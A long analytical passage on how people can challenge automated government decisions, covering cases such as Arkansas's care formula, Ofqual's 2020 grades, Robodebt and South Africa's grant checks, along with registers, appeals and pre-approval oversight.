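In 2016, Arkansas began using a formula instead of nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Some people lost many hours of help, and the nurses who visited them couldn't explain why. Legal aid lawyers sued and got to examine the formula. The software turned out to have handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which reduced many people's hours. Someone who saw only their own reduced total could not have discovered this. But a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the formula in 2018 because the state had not given the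 public proper notice of the change, not because of the error.

Houston's school district scored teachers using a statistical estimate of how much they had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. The company that calculated the scores treated its method as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores for mistakes. He did not think the company had to reveal its secrets, but reasoned that a public body should stop using a secret method if it cannot treat people fairly while using it. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

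SyRI was a Dutch system that combined records from several government agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because neither the court nor the people affected could check how the system worked.

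Secrecy hurt the government's case in Houston and The Hague, but the Wisconsin court upheld Loomis's sentence even though he couldn't examine how the company had calculated his COMPAS score. Public bodies have much more reason to disclose if courts treat secrecy as a fault in the decision. But this depends on someone bringing a case, and few people can bring one as the Houston teachers' union and the Dutch campaign groups did.

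### The right to an explanation in Europe

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-checking company. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to a clear explanation of which of their data the check had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be.

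Ofqual could have given the 18th-ranked student in its example such an explanation in two sentences: moving up one place would have turned the C into a B, and a higher grade from the teachers would have changed nothing. But this right applies only to solely automated decisions, and Ofqual maintained that its grades were not automated decisions.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people who are significantly harmed by a decision ask for its main elements and the role an AI system played in it. This right covers some decisions that a person makes using the output of a system the Act classes as high-risk. Other EU or national laws can restrict the right, and it may be of little use before December 2027, when the postponed duties for many of these systems begin.

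Simple systems may fall outside the AI Act. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, point out that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that are not AI. The Act would probably not cover a European equivalent of Robodebt, which relied on simple division.

### What public registers disclose

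Many governments disclose their systems through public registers. In the UK, public bodies complete a standard template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), and publish it in an online collection. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to do this. According to the official page *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, the requirement covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting the public.

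Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, counted fewer than ten registered tools in 2022 and roughly 80 by 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, puts the figure at 125 by April 2026. It also reports that departments met a target to publish records for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. The target excluded the public bodies attached to departments, and a department could meet it even if it had overlooked a tool. Nobody outside the publishing organisation checks the records, and Pi and colleagues found no penalty for failing to publish one.

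In China, private companies must register public-facing AI services before launch, and regulators can block a service or fine the company, but the public sees only a short summary. This gives regulators power over companies but doesn't let the public check the regulators.

AI registers also tend to leave out the information people would need to challenge a decision. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Most registers had fields for basic descriptions, but few had any for appeals, risks, the legal basis or outside evaluation. In the Netherlands, research that Peljto and colleagues review found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Amsterdam's and Helsinki's early registers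 left out sensitive uses such as detecting welfare fraud.

Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, many of these statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

The Dutch research did find one clear benefit. Completing an entry made civil servants think about whether the system was justified and what its legal basis was, which could improve a decision even if no outsider read the entry. At the department behind Robodebt, an honest official asked to state the scheme's legal basis in a register would have had to raise the alarm. But officials there misled another department and the Ombudsman, so they might have misled readers of a register too.

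Even a complete register doesn't help people who don't know that a system has affected them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people often don't know. A notice in the decision letter would reach them more reliably than an online register.

### Canada's visa triage system

Canada discloses more than most countries about the system that sorts applications for temporary resident visas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the official documents with what applicants wrote online.

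The system uses a decision tree, a series of branching questions, to sort applications by complexity. It can automatically find an applicant eligible for a visa, but only an officer can refuse a visa, and an officer still checks whether an eligible applicant may enter the country. Officers never see the triage rules or the system's analysis. This should protect them from automation bias, but it may also leave them unable to explain why a file took so long.

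The immigration department published an impact assessment with 65 questions about risks and 41 about reducing them. Only nine of the risk questions called for a long written answer. The assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate, the second of four levels, and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It described bias tests and audit trails, but repeatedly noted that the underlying documents were not public. A government research body reviewed the system's decision tree and praised its transparency, but also suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

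Das and colleagues then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the three specific to temporary resident visas, which made up about 5% of the posts. People asked how much money was enough, whether a US visa would speed things up and how long they would wait. One said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had C$1,500 for a four-hour layover. Another wanted her parents with her when she gave birth, and worried that a second refusal would hurt their future chances.

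The researchers describe three gaps between the documents and applicants' experience. Applicants had to guess at the criteria, even though the documents explained the model to reviewers. They also suspected that nationality and place of application affected their treatment, although the documents described uniform procedures. Finally, the assessment described the effects as moderate and reversible, but someone facing a long wait could lose a job offer or a parent's help with a new baby.

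This is good evidence that publishing documents about a model may not answer the questions people have about their own cases. It is weaker evidence about the algorithm itself, because the posts rarely mentioned it and officers made all the refusals, including the one that puzzled the applicant with C$1,500. People who ask for help on Reddit may also be more confused or anxious than other applicants. A better refusal letter might have helped these applicants more than anything in the impact assessment.

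### Whether evidence matters more than explanation

Stewart argues that an explanation is of little use if the person cannot test it. Someone whose letter cites a risk score of 0.73 knows the reason for the decision but not whether the score is right. He lists five ways a challenge can fail: the person may get no reason, no evidence to test the reason, nowhere to complain, no standard for judging the complaint, or no remedy after winning.

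His main evidence is that challengers won 93% of finished cases when they had access to evidence but only 9% (one of 11) when they didn't. Explanations made almost no difference. With access, challengers won 94% of cases whether they had received a detailed explanation or none, and all four who had received a detailed explanation but had no access lost.

Besides the risk that stronger cases get more access, which Stewart acknowledges, the way he chose and classified the cases causes problems:

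- He searched regulators' enforcement records for settlements above US$50,000 and formal findings, which also met his definition of success. Regulators can usually demand evidence, so this part of the search favoured successful cases with access.
- In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims and no access if their claims were general. This partly builds the result into the classification, since specific claims are more likely to win.
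- His appendix lists 13 losses without access, but his main results count only ten, because the text treats the other three as cases with access. Of the 13, three were rulings that drivers for ride-hailing companies had to use private arbitration, and two were complaints on which a US regulator took no action.
- He records SyRI as a win with full access, although the challengers won largely because the government kept the model secret. Correcting this would make it two wins in 12 without access.
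- Ofqual's grades also count as a win with full access, but no court ruled on them.

One person classified all the cases. When he reclassified 50 of them two weeks later, he gave 47 the same access rating, which shows that he was consistent but not that he was right.

The 93% and 9% success rates are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if everyone got access. The Arkansas case still gives good support to the more modest claim that people need evidence to challenge a decision, because lawyers there needed the formula itself to find the fault.

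Stewart proposes letting people change the details of their own case to see whether the result changes. They would have 30 days to ask, up to 50 attempts, and access to the version of the system that made the decision. In the earlier Robodebt example, a claimant could have entered their earnings in the fortnights when they earned them and seen the A$7,020 debt disappear, without needing the source code.

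### Gaming, trade secrets and overload

Some secrecy protects a system from people who would exploit it. If a tax authority published exactly which claims it checks, dishonest applicants would avoid making those claims. Lazar accepts this, but replies that officials can explain such a system in private to elected representatives. Stewart would let licensed representatives test fraud-detection systems on people's behalf. Because agencies could rig a system to behave better in tests than in real decisions, he would also have regulators run unannounced tests.

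The risk of gaming is a weaker reason for secrecy when people cannot change the facts a system uses. No student could alter a school's results from 2017 to 2019. Schools could have exploited the rule for small classes only until they submitted their grades in June, so the risk of gaming did not justify keeping the method secret for the next two months. The UK's current *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows organisations to withhold details that would make gaming possible. Such an exemption should end once gaming is no longer possible.

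Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting methods they paid to develop, and they might refuse to work for governments that publish everything. But that interest doesn't entitle a government to make decisions nobody can check. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person affected by the decision may see. A government can also insist on access for auditors and claimants before it signs a contract.

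Disclosure can also give people more detail than they can use. Few 18-year-olds would read 300 pages of statistics on the day they lost a university place. However, statisticians and journalists can read a long report on other people's behalf if it is published early enough. The Dutch research similarly recommended writing registers for watchdogs and other intermediaries if the aim is to help outsiders hold public bodies to account.

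Students needed a much shorter explanation. Ofqual could have told those in larger classes that their school's past results would largely determine how many of each grade it got, and that their teachers' ranking would determine who got them. It could also have told them that about four in ten grades had been wrong in tests of the method. Most students could have understood this and taken it to their MPs before results day.

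## Do appeal routes correct wrong decisions?

Students who understood Ofqual's method before results day could have complained to an MP, but anyone who then received a wrong grade needed someone who could change it. People usually reach that person through an appeal.

### The case for appeals

Appeals bring in facts that a system lacked. Software decides from records, and the person affected often knows what is missing or out of date. Robodebt's claimants, for example, knew which fortnights they had worked. Appeals also direct scarce staff time to disputed cases. An official who reviews every decision may introduce more errors than they correct, but people whose decisions were correct have less reason to appeal, so the cases that reach a reviewer are more likely to contain errors.

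Another argument for appeals is that they show respect for people. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, describe the ability to contest important decisions as a way to uphold people's dignity and autonomy. Letting people object, and requiring an official to reply, treats them as more than records to process, even when the appeal fails, provided that somebody considered it.

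Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 responses to AI ethics principles that Australia's government had proposed. The respondents disagreed about what a right to contest should include, but they agreed that it should protect individuals, and they expected it to work much like a challenge to a human decision. That expectation may be mistaken, because faulty software routinely repeats the same error in a thousand cases, which human officials rarely do. An ordinary appeal process hears those cases one at a time, if at all.

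### How England's grade appeals would have worked

Ofqual published the rules for appealing against the 2020 grades in its *Extraordinary regulatory framework* (2020), the day after A-level results came out. Only a school or college could appeal, so a student whose school declined could not. The school had to prove that the exam board had not followed its procedures, had used the wrong data, or had made an administrative error when it issued the result. The school could see the data behind its grades and choose whether to share any of it with the student.

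"Wrong data" had a narrow meaning. A school could correct a mix-up between two students with similar names, but not revise a teacher's judgement about a grade or a place in the rank order. (Students who suspected bias could complain to the school or allege malpractice to the exam board.) A school also could not appeal on the grounds that the original records of its past results contained a mistake, or that the exam boards had failed to match a student to their GCSEs.

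Under these rules, students could not appeal a grade just because the model had predicted it wrongly. If the 39% error rate from the 2019 tests had applied to all A-level grades, about 280,000 would have been wrong, many of them in the student's favour. A student ranked 18th who would have earned a B in the exam but received a C had no grounds for appeal, because the data were correct and the model had calculated the grade correctly from them.

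The guidance allowed for exceptional cases, where a school could show that its earlier students were a poor guide to this year's. For instance, a single-sex school might have become mixed, or results might have improved under a new head. A school could also point to teachers' grades that had a very different pattern from past results. FE Week's *Ofqual confirms final appeals process for GCSEs and A levels* quotes Ofqual as saying this could cover students of unusually high ability. But schools would mostly have to argue from statistics. They could not rely on mock exams, standardised tests, inspection reports or a rising trend in results, and they would win only if the exam board could find another calculation likely to be more accurate.

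The brilliant student in the earlier example, whose school had no recent A*s, needed an appeal of this kind. One A* hardly changes the pattern of grades in a class of 30. The student's best evidence, such as a mock exam paper, was not allowed, and only Williamson's short-lived plan for mock exam appeals would have allowed it.

### Why Ofqual left known anomalies to appeals

Ofqual had looked for such students before results day. Its searches flagged 0.4% of A-level entries when starting from GCSE results and 0.3% when starting from teachers' grades, or very roughly 2,200 to 2,900 grades. Ofqual had a reasonable explanation for not correcting these grades itself, which was that many cases remained unclear after it examined them individually.

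The model lowered one student, ranked first of 20, from an A* to an A. The school's proposed grades for that class were on average only 0.05 of a grade above the model's, so the drop looked unfair. The model lowered another student, ranked first of 37, from an A* to a C. That school's proposed grades averaged 1.19 grades above the model's, so some reduction seemed right, but nobody could tell how much. The search based on GCSEs was also poor at finding students the model had harmed. Among students whose GCSEs stood out from their classmates', 64% had received exactly the grade their teachers proposed, compared with 59% of all A-level entries.

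Automatic correction would therefore have raised some grades wrongly and missed other students who deserved higher ones. Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that these cases needed human judgement, and Ofqual later wrote that appeals would have combined the statistics with richer evidence about the student and the school. That was a good reason to rely on appeals, but it is hard to reconcile with guidance that excluded most of the evidence a school had about this year's students.

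### Why a late correction was worth little

English universities make most of their offers before results day, conditional on certain grades. When students miss those grades, universities offer the spare places to others, and popular courses can fill within days. A student who regained an A on appeal in mid-September might have found the course full and had to wait a year.

Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) described an appeal process with two stages, a check by the exam board's own staff and then a review by an independent person. A school had 14 days after the first decision to request the independent review. If a school had appealed on results day, waited a week for the first decision and used all 14 days, the review would have started on 3 September, four days before the deadline for students to meet the conditions of their university offers. The universities minister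 had asked universities to hold places for students who were appealing, and some promised deferred places, but a student whose appeal ran past the deadline could still lose a year. Appeals therefore had to be fast as well as fair, and Ofqual expected them to deal with cases too difficult to settle during the summer.

A wrongly claimed debt is easier to reverse because the government can return the money, but a refund two years later does not undo an eviction the debt led to.

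### Australia's tribunals

Robodebt's claimants had a much stronger right of appeal. After asking the department to review a debt, a person could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reconsidered the facts and accepted new evidence, such as old payslips. Its members rejected income averaging as proof of a debt and repeatedly set debts aside.

Each ruling at the tribunal's first level settled one person's debt but did not bind the department in other cases. The tribunal heard cases in private and generally did not publish its decisions, so the next claimant was unlikely to know that the argument had worked before, and journalists and MPs could not easily see the pattern.

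An agency does not have to accept every first-level ruling as settling the law, since tribunal members can be wrong or disagree with one another. But the department could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which published its decisions, and Carney, the former tribunal member, criticised it for not doing so. An appeal would have forced the department to defend averaging publicly. By not appealing, it lost only the debts of people who complained.

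The tribunal corrected wrong decisions for the people who reached it. But the government eventually had to refund about 381,000 people, and no process that heard each case separately could have corrected them all in a reasonable time.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced this grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with too little money to support themselves. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Software checks applicants' bank accounts and compares their details with government databases, including tax and unemployment insurance records. Applicants whose income appears to exceed R624 a month do not qualify.

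The bank check shows that money arrived, but not why. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, points out that a deposit might be a loan or money meant for someone else. Gaffley's organisation has intervened in the court case over the grant to warn about such systems. The people who challenged the system in court cited a 2021 estimate that it wrongly rejected about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people (35%) because the employment data in its databases was one to two years old.

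Appeals were supposed to catch these mistakes, but rules introduced in August 2021 moved appeals online and barred new evidence. In a hypothetical case, a woman with no income receives R700 from her sister to buy a school uniform for the sister's child, and she is rejected because the bank check counts the money as income. When she appeals, she cannot submit her sister's message explaining the payment. A second check finds the same R700, and she is rejected again.

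In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala struck down the online-only applications, the bank and database checks, and the ban on new evidence in appeals (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*). He lifted the ban by deleting the word "not" from the regulation on appeals. The government had barely defended the ban. Its lawyers conceded that appeals did not allow further evidence. The National Treasury, which relied on appeals to protect against mistaken rejections, accepted that the government might widen them.

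Twala also found that the government had kept using inaccurate checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money, according to the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the organisations that brought the case. If he was right, the weak appeal process also served that purpose.

The government challenged the judgment, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer said about 15 million people were on the system and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". He acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected.

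His point about scale is a strong argument against having officials decide every application, since 15 million applications a month at ten minutes each would need about 16,700 full-time staff. It is a much weaker argument against hearing new evidence on appeal. At the same speed, 300,000 appeals a month would need only about 330 staff.

*SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that, according to the organisations challenging the system, 99% of appeals failed. It also describes the High Court's finding that appeals repeated the same flawed checks. Most of the people who appealed might have been ineligible, so the 99% figure alone does not prove that appeals were useless. But if even a third had been eligible, a 1% success rate would mean that at most about one in 33 eligible appellants won.

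Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. The department was waiting for the ruling before it finalised a permanent replacement. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so the government may not yet have had to carry out Twala's order 22 months after the judgment.

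### How institutions respond to challenges

In *Push and Pushback*, Pi and colleagues also identified six ways institutions responded when people challenged their systems in the 43 disputes: denying responsibility, denying or minimising the harm, restricting who could bring a challenge and where, defending the algorithm, withholding information, and making small or slow concessions.

In the dispute over Arkansas's home-care formula, officials made exceptions for individual claimants but resisted an audit of the system or a change to the algorithm. Pi and colleagues treat relief for one person and repair of the system as separate outcomes. They found that institutions often granted individual relief without repairing the system, as Australia's Robodebt officials did in Madeleine Masterton's case.

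An appeal process can even become an obstacle to going to court. Arkansas argued that residents had to use up its internal appeals before they could sue, but the state's Supreme Court rejected this. Requiring internal appeals first can be reasonable, because they are cheaper and spare the courts many simple mistakes. But it makes little sense when the complaint is about the formula and the person hearing the appeal has to apply it.

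Winning in court may not be enough either. In Idaho, disabled people challenged a secret formula that set their care budgets, and a 2017 settlement required the state to replace it, but the state had still not finished doing so in 2026. These cases do not show how often institutions behave like this, since an agency that quietly fixed its software after the first successful appeal would probably not appear in the collection.

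### What success rates leave out

After the government withdrew the calculated grades in 2020, schools appealed mostly to correct their own mistakes. According to Ofqual's provisional figures, they won 77% of their 1,355 appeals over A-levels and AS levels (a related qualification) and 83% of their 2,215 GCSE appeals. About 92% of these appeals concerned errors in the data that schools had submitted. A school that finds it entered the wrong grade can usually prove it, so the high success rate is unsurprising.

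In South Africa, where people could not submit new evidence, the reported success rate for appeals was 1%. That rate does not measure how many of the original decisions were wrong. In England, appeals changed 4,650 of about 6 million grades, or 0.08%. Perhaps half of all A-level centre assessment grades were too high, but hardly anyone appeals against a grade that is too high.

The people who appeal may also differ from those a system harms most. Private schools submitted about 26% of the A-level and AS appeals, though they teach a smaller share of sixth-formers. Lyons and colleagues list cost, lack of time and not knowing one's legal rights as barriers to challenging decisions in court, and say these matter most where automated decisions disproportionately affect vulnerable people. South Africa's online-only process added another barrier for people without phones or internet access.

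In a hypothetical case, an agency makes 10,000 decisions, and 800 of them wrongly harm someone. If 15% of those people appeal and 70% of the 120 appeals succeed, the agency corrects 84 decisions and leaves 716 wrong. Deciding every appeal correctly would help only 36 more people, while raising the share who appeal to half would help 196 more, even if the success rate stayed at 70%.

The agency might also conclude that its system works well, since successful appeals amount to only 0.84% of decisions. A random audit would correct that impression. If auditors carefully checked 400 of the 10,000 cases, they would expect to find about 32 errors, or 8%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

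1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400) ≈ 0.027

The margin of error is 2.7 percentage points, so the true error rate was probably between 5.3% and 10.7%. The audit directly corrects fewer decisions than appeals do, but it shows that hundreds of other people need help.

The audit may also help to find the errors. If 500 of the 800 errors came from one outdated employment database, about 20 of those would turn up in the audit, probably enough for someone to notice the pattern. The agency could then correct all 500, whether or not the people affected had appealed.

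| What the agency does | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Hears appeals from 15% of those harmed, and 70% win | 84 | 716 |
| Hears the same appeals, and all of them win | 120 | 680 |
| Hears appeals from 50% of those harmed, and 70% win | 280 | 520 |
| Corrects everyone harmed by the database, and hears appeals from 15% of the rest, of whom 70% win | About 532 | About 268 |

Appeals can reveal the same pattern if someone reads them together. In this example, about 53 of the 84 successful appeals would involve the faulty database.

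### What makes an appeal work

Where possible, a harmful decision should not take effect until the appeal is over. An agency can delay collecting a debt, and a university can reserve a place. Some people will appeal only to gain time, and the agency may never recover what it pays them. But losing a month's payment of a R370 grant is a small harm compared with leaving an eligible person without food.

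A person who appeals also needs to be able to add evidence. Otherwise the appeal can catch errors in applying the rules but not false or missing facts, which the affected person is best placed to notice.

Independent review matters more when an appeal challenges the agency's method than when it points out a typing error. Staff can fix a typing error without outside help, but an internal reviewer who upholds a complaint about the method has to rule against their employer's policy. In England in 2020, the exam boards' own staff made nearly all the corrections, and only about five of the 95 independent reviews led to a different grade.

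Finally, the agency should correct the decisions of everyone affected by the same fault. Ofqual's guidance partly allowed for this. If an exam board had confused two schools' records, one appeal could cover every subject at the school, and the boards had to take reasonable steps to avoid lowering anyone's grade. A benefits agency could go further by searching its files for similar cases after each successful appeal. But a tribunal member hearing one person's case usually cannot order such a search, and an agency that expects to pay refunds has little reason to start one.

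## The case for holding the institution to account instead of the reviewer

A tribunal member could cancel one Robodebt debt but could not stop the software from producing more. Only the government could stop the software, and it never had to justify the scheme to anyone outside government before starting it. Green, who doubts that human reviewers catch enough errors, proposes "institutional oversight", which would put the main check earlier, when an agency decides whether to use a system.

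### Approval before use

Under his proposal, the agency first writes a report that explains why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and gives evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body then reviews the report and must give approval before the agency can use the algorithm.

Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition and predictive policing, because he thinks greater accuracy would not make them just. For other uses, the agency has to consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. That trust depends on tests for the specific task, a reliable measure of the outcome, and access to the code and data, and the agency needs stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

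| | Decision needs little individual judgement | Decision needs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |

Green would let an algorithm assist human decision-makers only if research shows that it improves their decisions. He is not against automation as such, though, since he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse when the algorithm mainly decides.

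The agency then has to test people and the algorithm together. It would start with quick experiments on members of the public to find problems, then repeat them with the professionals who will use the system. After launch, it would keep checking for problems such as racial disparities in when staff override the algorithm. None of the existing policies Green surveyed required agencies to test people and algorithms together before launch.

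For the second stage, he suggests adapting procedures that already exist. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and the council discusses their reports at a public meeting. American federal agencies that want to change a regulation must publish a draft, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to them, and courts often check whether the agencies have done so.

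### What Ofqual would have had to answer in April 2020

Ofqual's consultation that month asked people whether they agreed with its aims for the grading model. Green's procedure would have required answers to harder questions:

- Should a school's past results limit a student's grade, however good the student is?
- How often does the model get a grade wrong, and how often is too often?
- Can teachers rank students accurately enough for one place to decide a grade?
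- Who will correct the grades of exceptional students, using what evidence, and will they do it before universities fill their places?

Officials had some evidence on the third question, but it concerned teachers' predicted grades, not their rankings. Ofqual could have asked pairs of teachers who shared a class to rank it separately, then counted how often they placed a student on different sides of a likely grade boundary. This would have measured consistency, not accuracy, but frequent disagreement would have been a clear warning that the rankings were unreliable.

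Ofqual was still developing the model in April, so it could not yet have given an error rate. To work, Green's procedure would have needed two approvals, one for the aim in April and another for the tested model by early July. MPs would then have seen, while universities still had time to plan extra places, that the model got about four grades in ten wrong.

They might have approved it anyway, since ministers wanted it and every alternative had problems. Approval would not have made any grade more accurate, but someone would have had to sign the justification, which would have made it harder for Ofqual and the department to blame each other in September.

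### Canada's impact levels

Canada has a partial version of this system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to most federal departments. Before launching a system, a department must complete a questionnaire about its risks and publish the result. It must also consult its lawyers from the concept stage, which Robodebt's history suggests is worthwhile only if someone acts on their advice. The questionnaire gives the system one of four impact levels, and in the Directive's 2023 text these have the following consequences:

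| Impact level | Expert review | Who makes the final decision about a person | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | None | The system can | No special approval |
| II (moderate) | At least one expert | The system can | No special approval |
| III (high) | At least one expert | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV (very high) | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

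These rules apply to partly automated decisions as well as fully automated ones. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they cover systems that give an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of a client's file. A department therefore cannot avoid them by having an officer sign off on the decision.

The rules were still in force in November 2026, when *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) described them as mandatory for federal institutions. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risks in Canada. Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that the government has also consulted on adding duties about automated decisions to the Privacy Act, with findings due this winter.

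Unlike Green's proposal, Canada's system keeps approval inside government and requires no special approval for systems at the two lower levels. The Directive also requires a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV, but it doesn't require evidence that the human will catch errors. If England's grades had counted as high-impact, an official would have had to make the final decision on nearly six million of them, probably by signing long lists.

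The scoring has weaknesses too. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* allows up to 169 points for risk and 77 for precautions. A system that scored 90 for risk, or 53%, would be at level III. If the department also scored at least 62 for precautions, the tool would take 15% off the risk score, reducing it to 76.5, or 45%. The system would then drop to level II and no longer need a human final decision or the senior official's approval. Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know. For questions about risk, this makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it. Giving unknown risks the highest score would encourage departments to find out.

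The rules exempt the Canada Revenue Agency from assessment, although the worst Dutch benefit failures happened at a tax authority. They also exempt software that only performs calculations or applies clear legal criteria. Robodebt's averaging was a simple calculation that officials presented as consistent with the law, so a department making the same mistake might conclude that its system was exempt.

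Evidence on compliance is thin. Departments had completed only two assessments when The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported on an internal review of the rules. By April 2024, the public register of assessments had 18 entries, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Many of those initiatives probably needed no assessment because they did not help to make decisions about people. In *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, the immigration department (IRCC) reported a perfect compliance score, but a department can complete every form without changing its system.

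### The United States and Australia

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which set the American federal rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using a system. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, so the agency partly controls its own exemptions.

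An audit from shortly before the memorandum suggests that new rules and job titles are not enough. The Department of Homeland Security had issued guidance on AI, appointed a chief AI officer and set up working groups, but its inspector general still found gaps in the department's oversight, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

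Australia has moved more slowly. The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, but the Attorney-General's Department was still working on reform in January 2026. That month, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. The review identified 64 statutes that let computers make decisions and checked the websites of the 23 agencies they cover. Four agencies disclosed that they used automated decision-making, nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it in the information the law requires them to publish. None had published a policy on it.

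An agency with the power to automate does not necessarily use it, and the commissioner found outside evidence of undisclosed use at only two agencies. But one of these statutes has let computers make social security decisions since 2001, long before Robodebt, and it did not make income averaging lawful. A reform that covers only whether an agency may automate would again leave that fault unaddressed.

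### Records of the whole process

Anyone who audits a system needs to know how people chose it, built it and used it. Cobbe and colleagues call a process "reviewable" if its records let an outsider check every stage, from commissioning to the effects of the decisions. They warn that officials often don't record the human side of a system because they don't realise anyone will need that information. England's Department for Education, for example, has no record of exactly how ministers decided to cancel the 2020 exams.

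The failures described so far suggest what such records should contain:

| Stage | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The aim, the legal advice and who saw it | Robodebt's Cabinet proposal left out averaging after officials had questioned its legality |
| Choosing data | Where the data come from and how old they are | South Africa's grant system used employment data that were one to two years old |
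| Testing | Error rates, including for unusual cases | Ofqual knew its model might misgrade exceptional students |
| Individual decisions | The data used, and what any reviewer read or changed | MiDAS could find fraud without anyone opening the file |
| Effects | Appeals and corrections, grouped by cause | Australian tribunals rejected averaging one debt at a time |

An auditor can miss an important document among thousands of irrelevant ones, so recording everything would not help. Incomplete records can also mislead. If an agency logs what its caseworkers do but not what its managers tell them, an investigation will tend to blame the caseworkers. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want agencies to decide what to record based on who will use the records and why. A court examining the legality of a decision needs different information from an engineer looking for a fault.

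### How organisations come to drop a system

Records are of limited use if nobody can stop a system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, including the one used for England's grades. In 24 cases, at least one user had dropped the algorithm. The researchers chose well-documented campaigns, so this share cannot be used to estimate how often protest works.

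Most of the 24 ended because the organisation that built or used the system chose to drop it, usually under public pressure. Oregon stopped using a child-welfare tool two weeks after a critical news story, although its pilot had been running for four years. Courts and regulators could force an unwilling owner to stop, but this took much longer, often years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care budgets had been cut spent more than US$40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time.

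Because Missouri announced its plan for a home-care algorithm before using it, legal aid groups, researchers and home-care nurses had time to test it. They filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate who would lose help, and the state dropped the plan before it could harm anyone. Green wants agencies to run a similar test themselves, but in Missouri outsiders had to organise it.

Systems were harder to remove once other work depended on them. When Arkansas lost its court case, officials had to scramble to find another way to allocate care. Johnson and colleagues recommend planning and budgeting for a replacement from the start. England happened to have a replacement in 2020 because schools had already submitted their own grades.

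An approval could also set conditions for stopping. Michigan could have agreed to suspend MiDAS if a monthly check showed that more than, say, 10% of its fraud findings were wrong. Since 93% were wrong, a random check of 50 findings would have shown about 47 errors in the first month, nearly two years before the automatic findings stopped.

### Objections and replies

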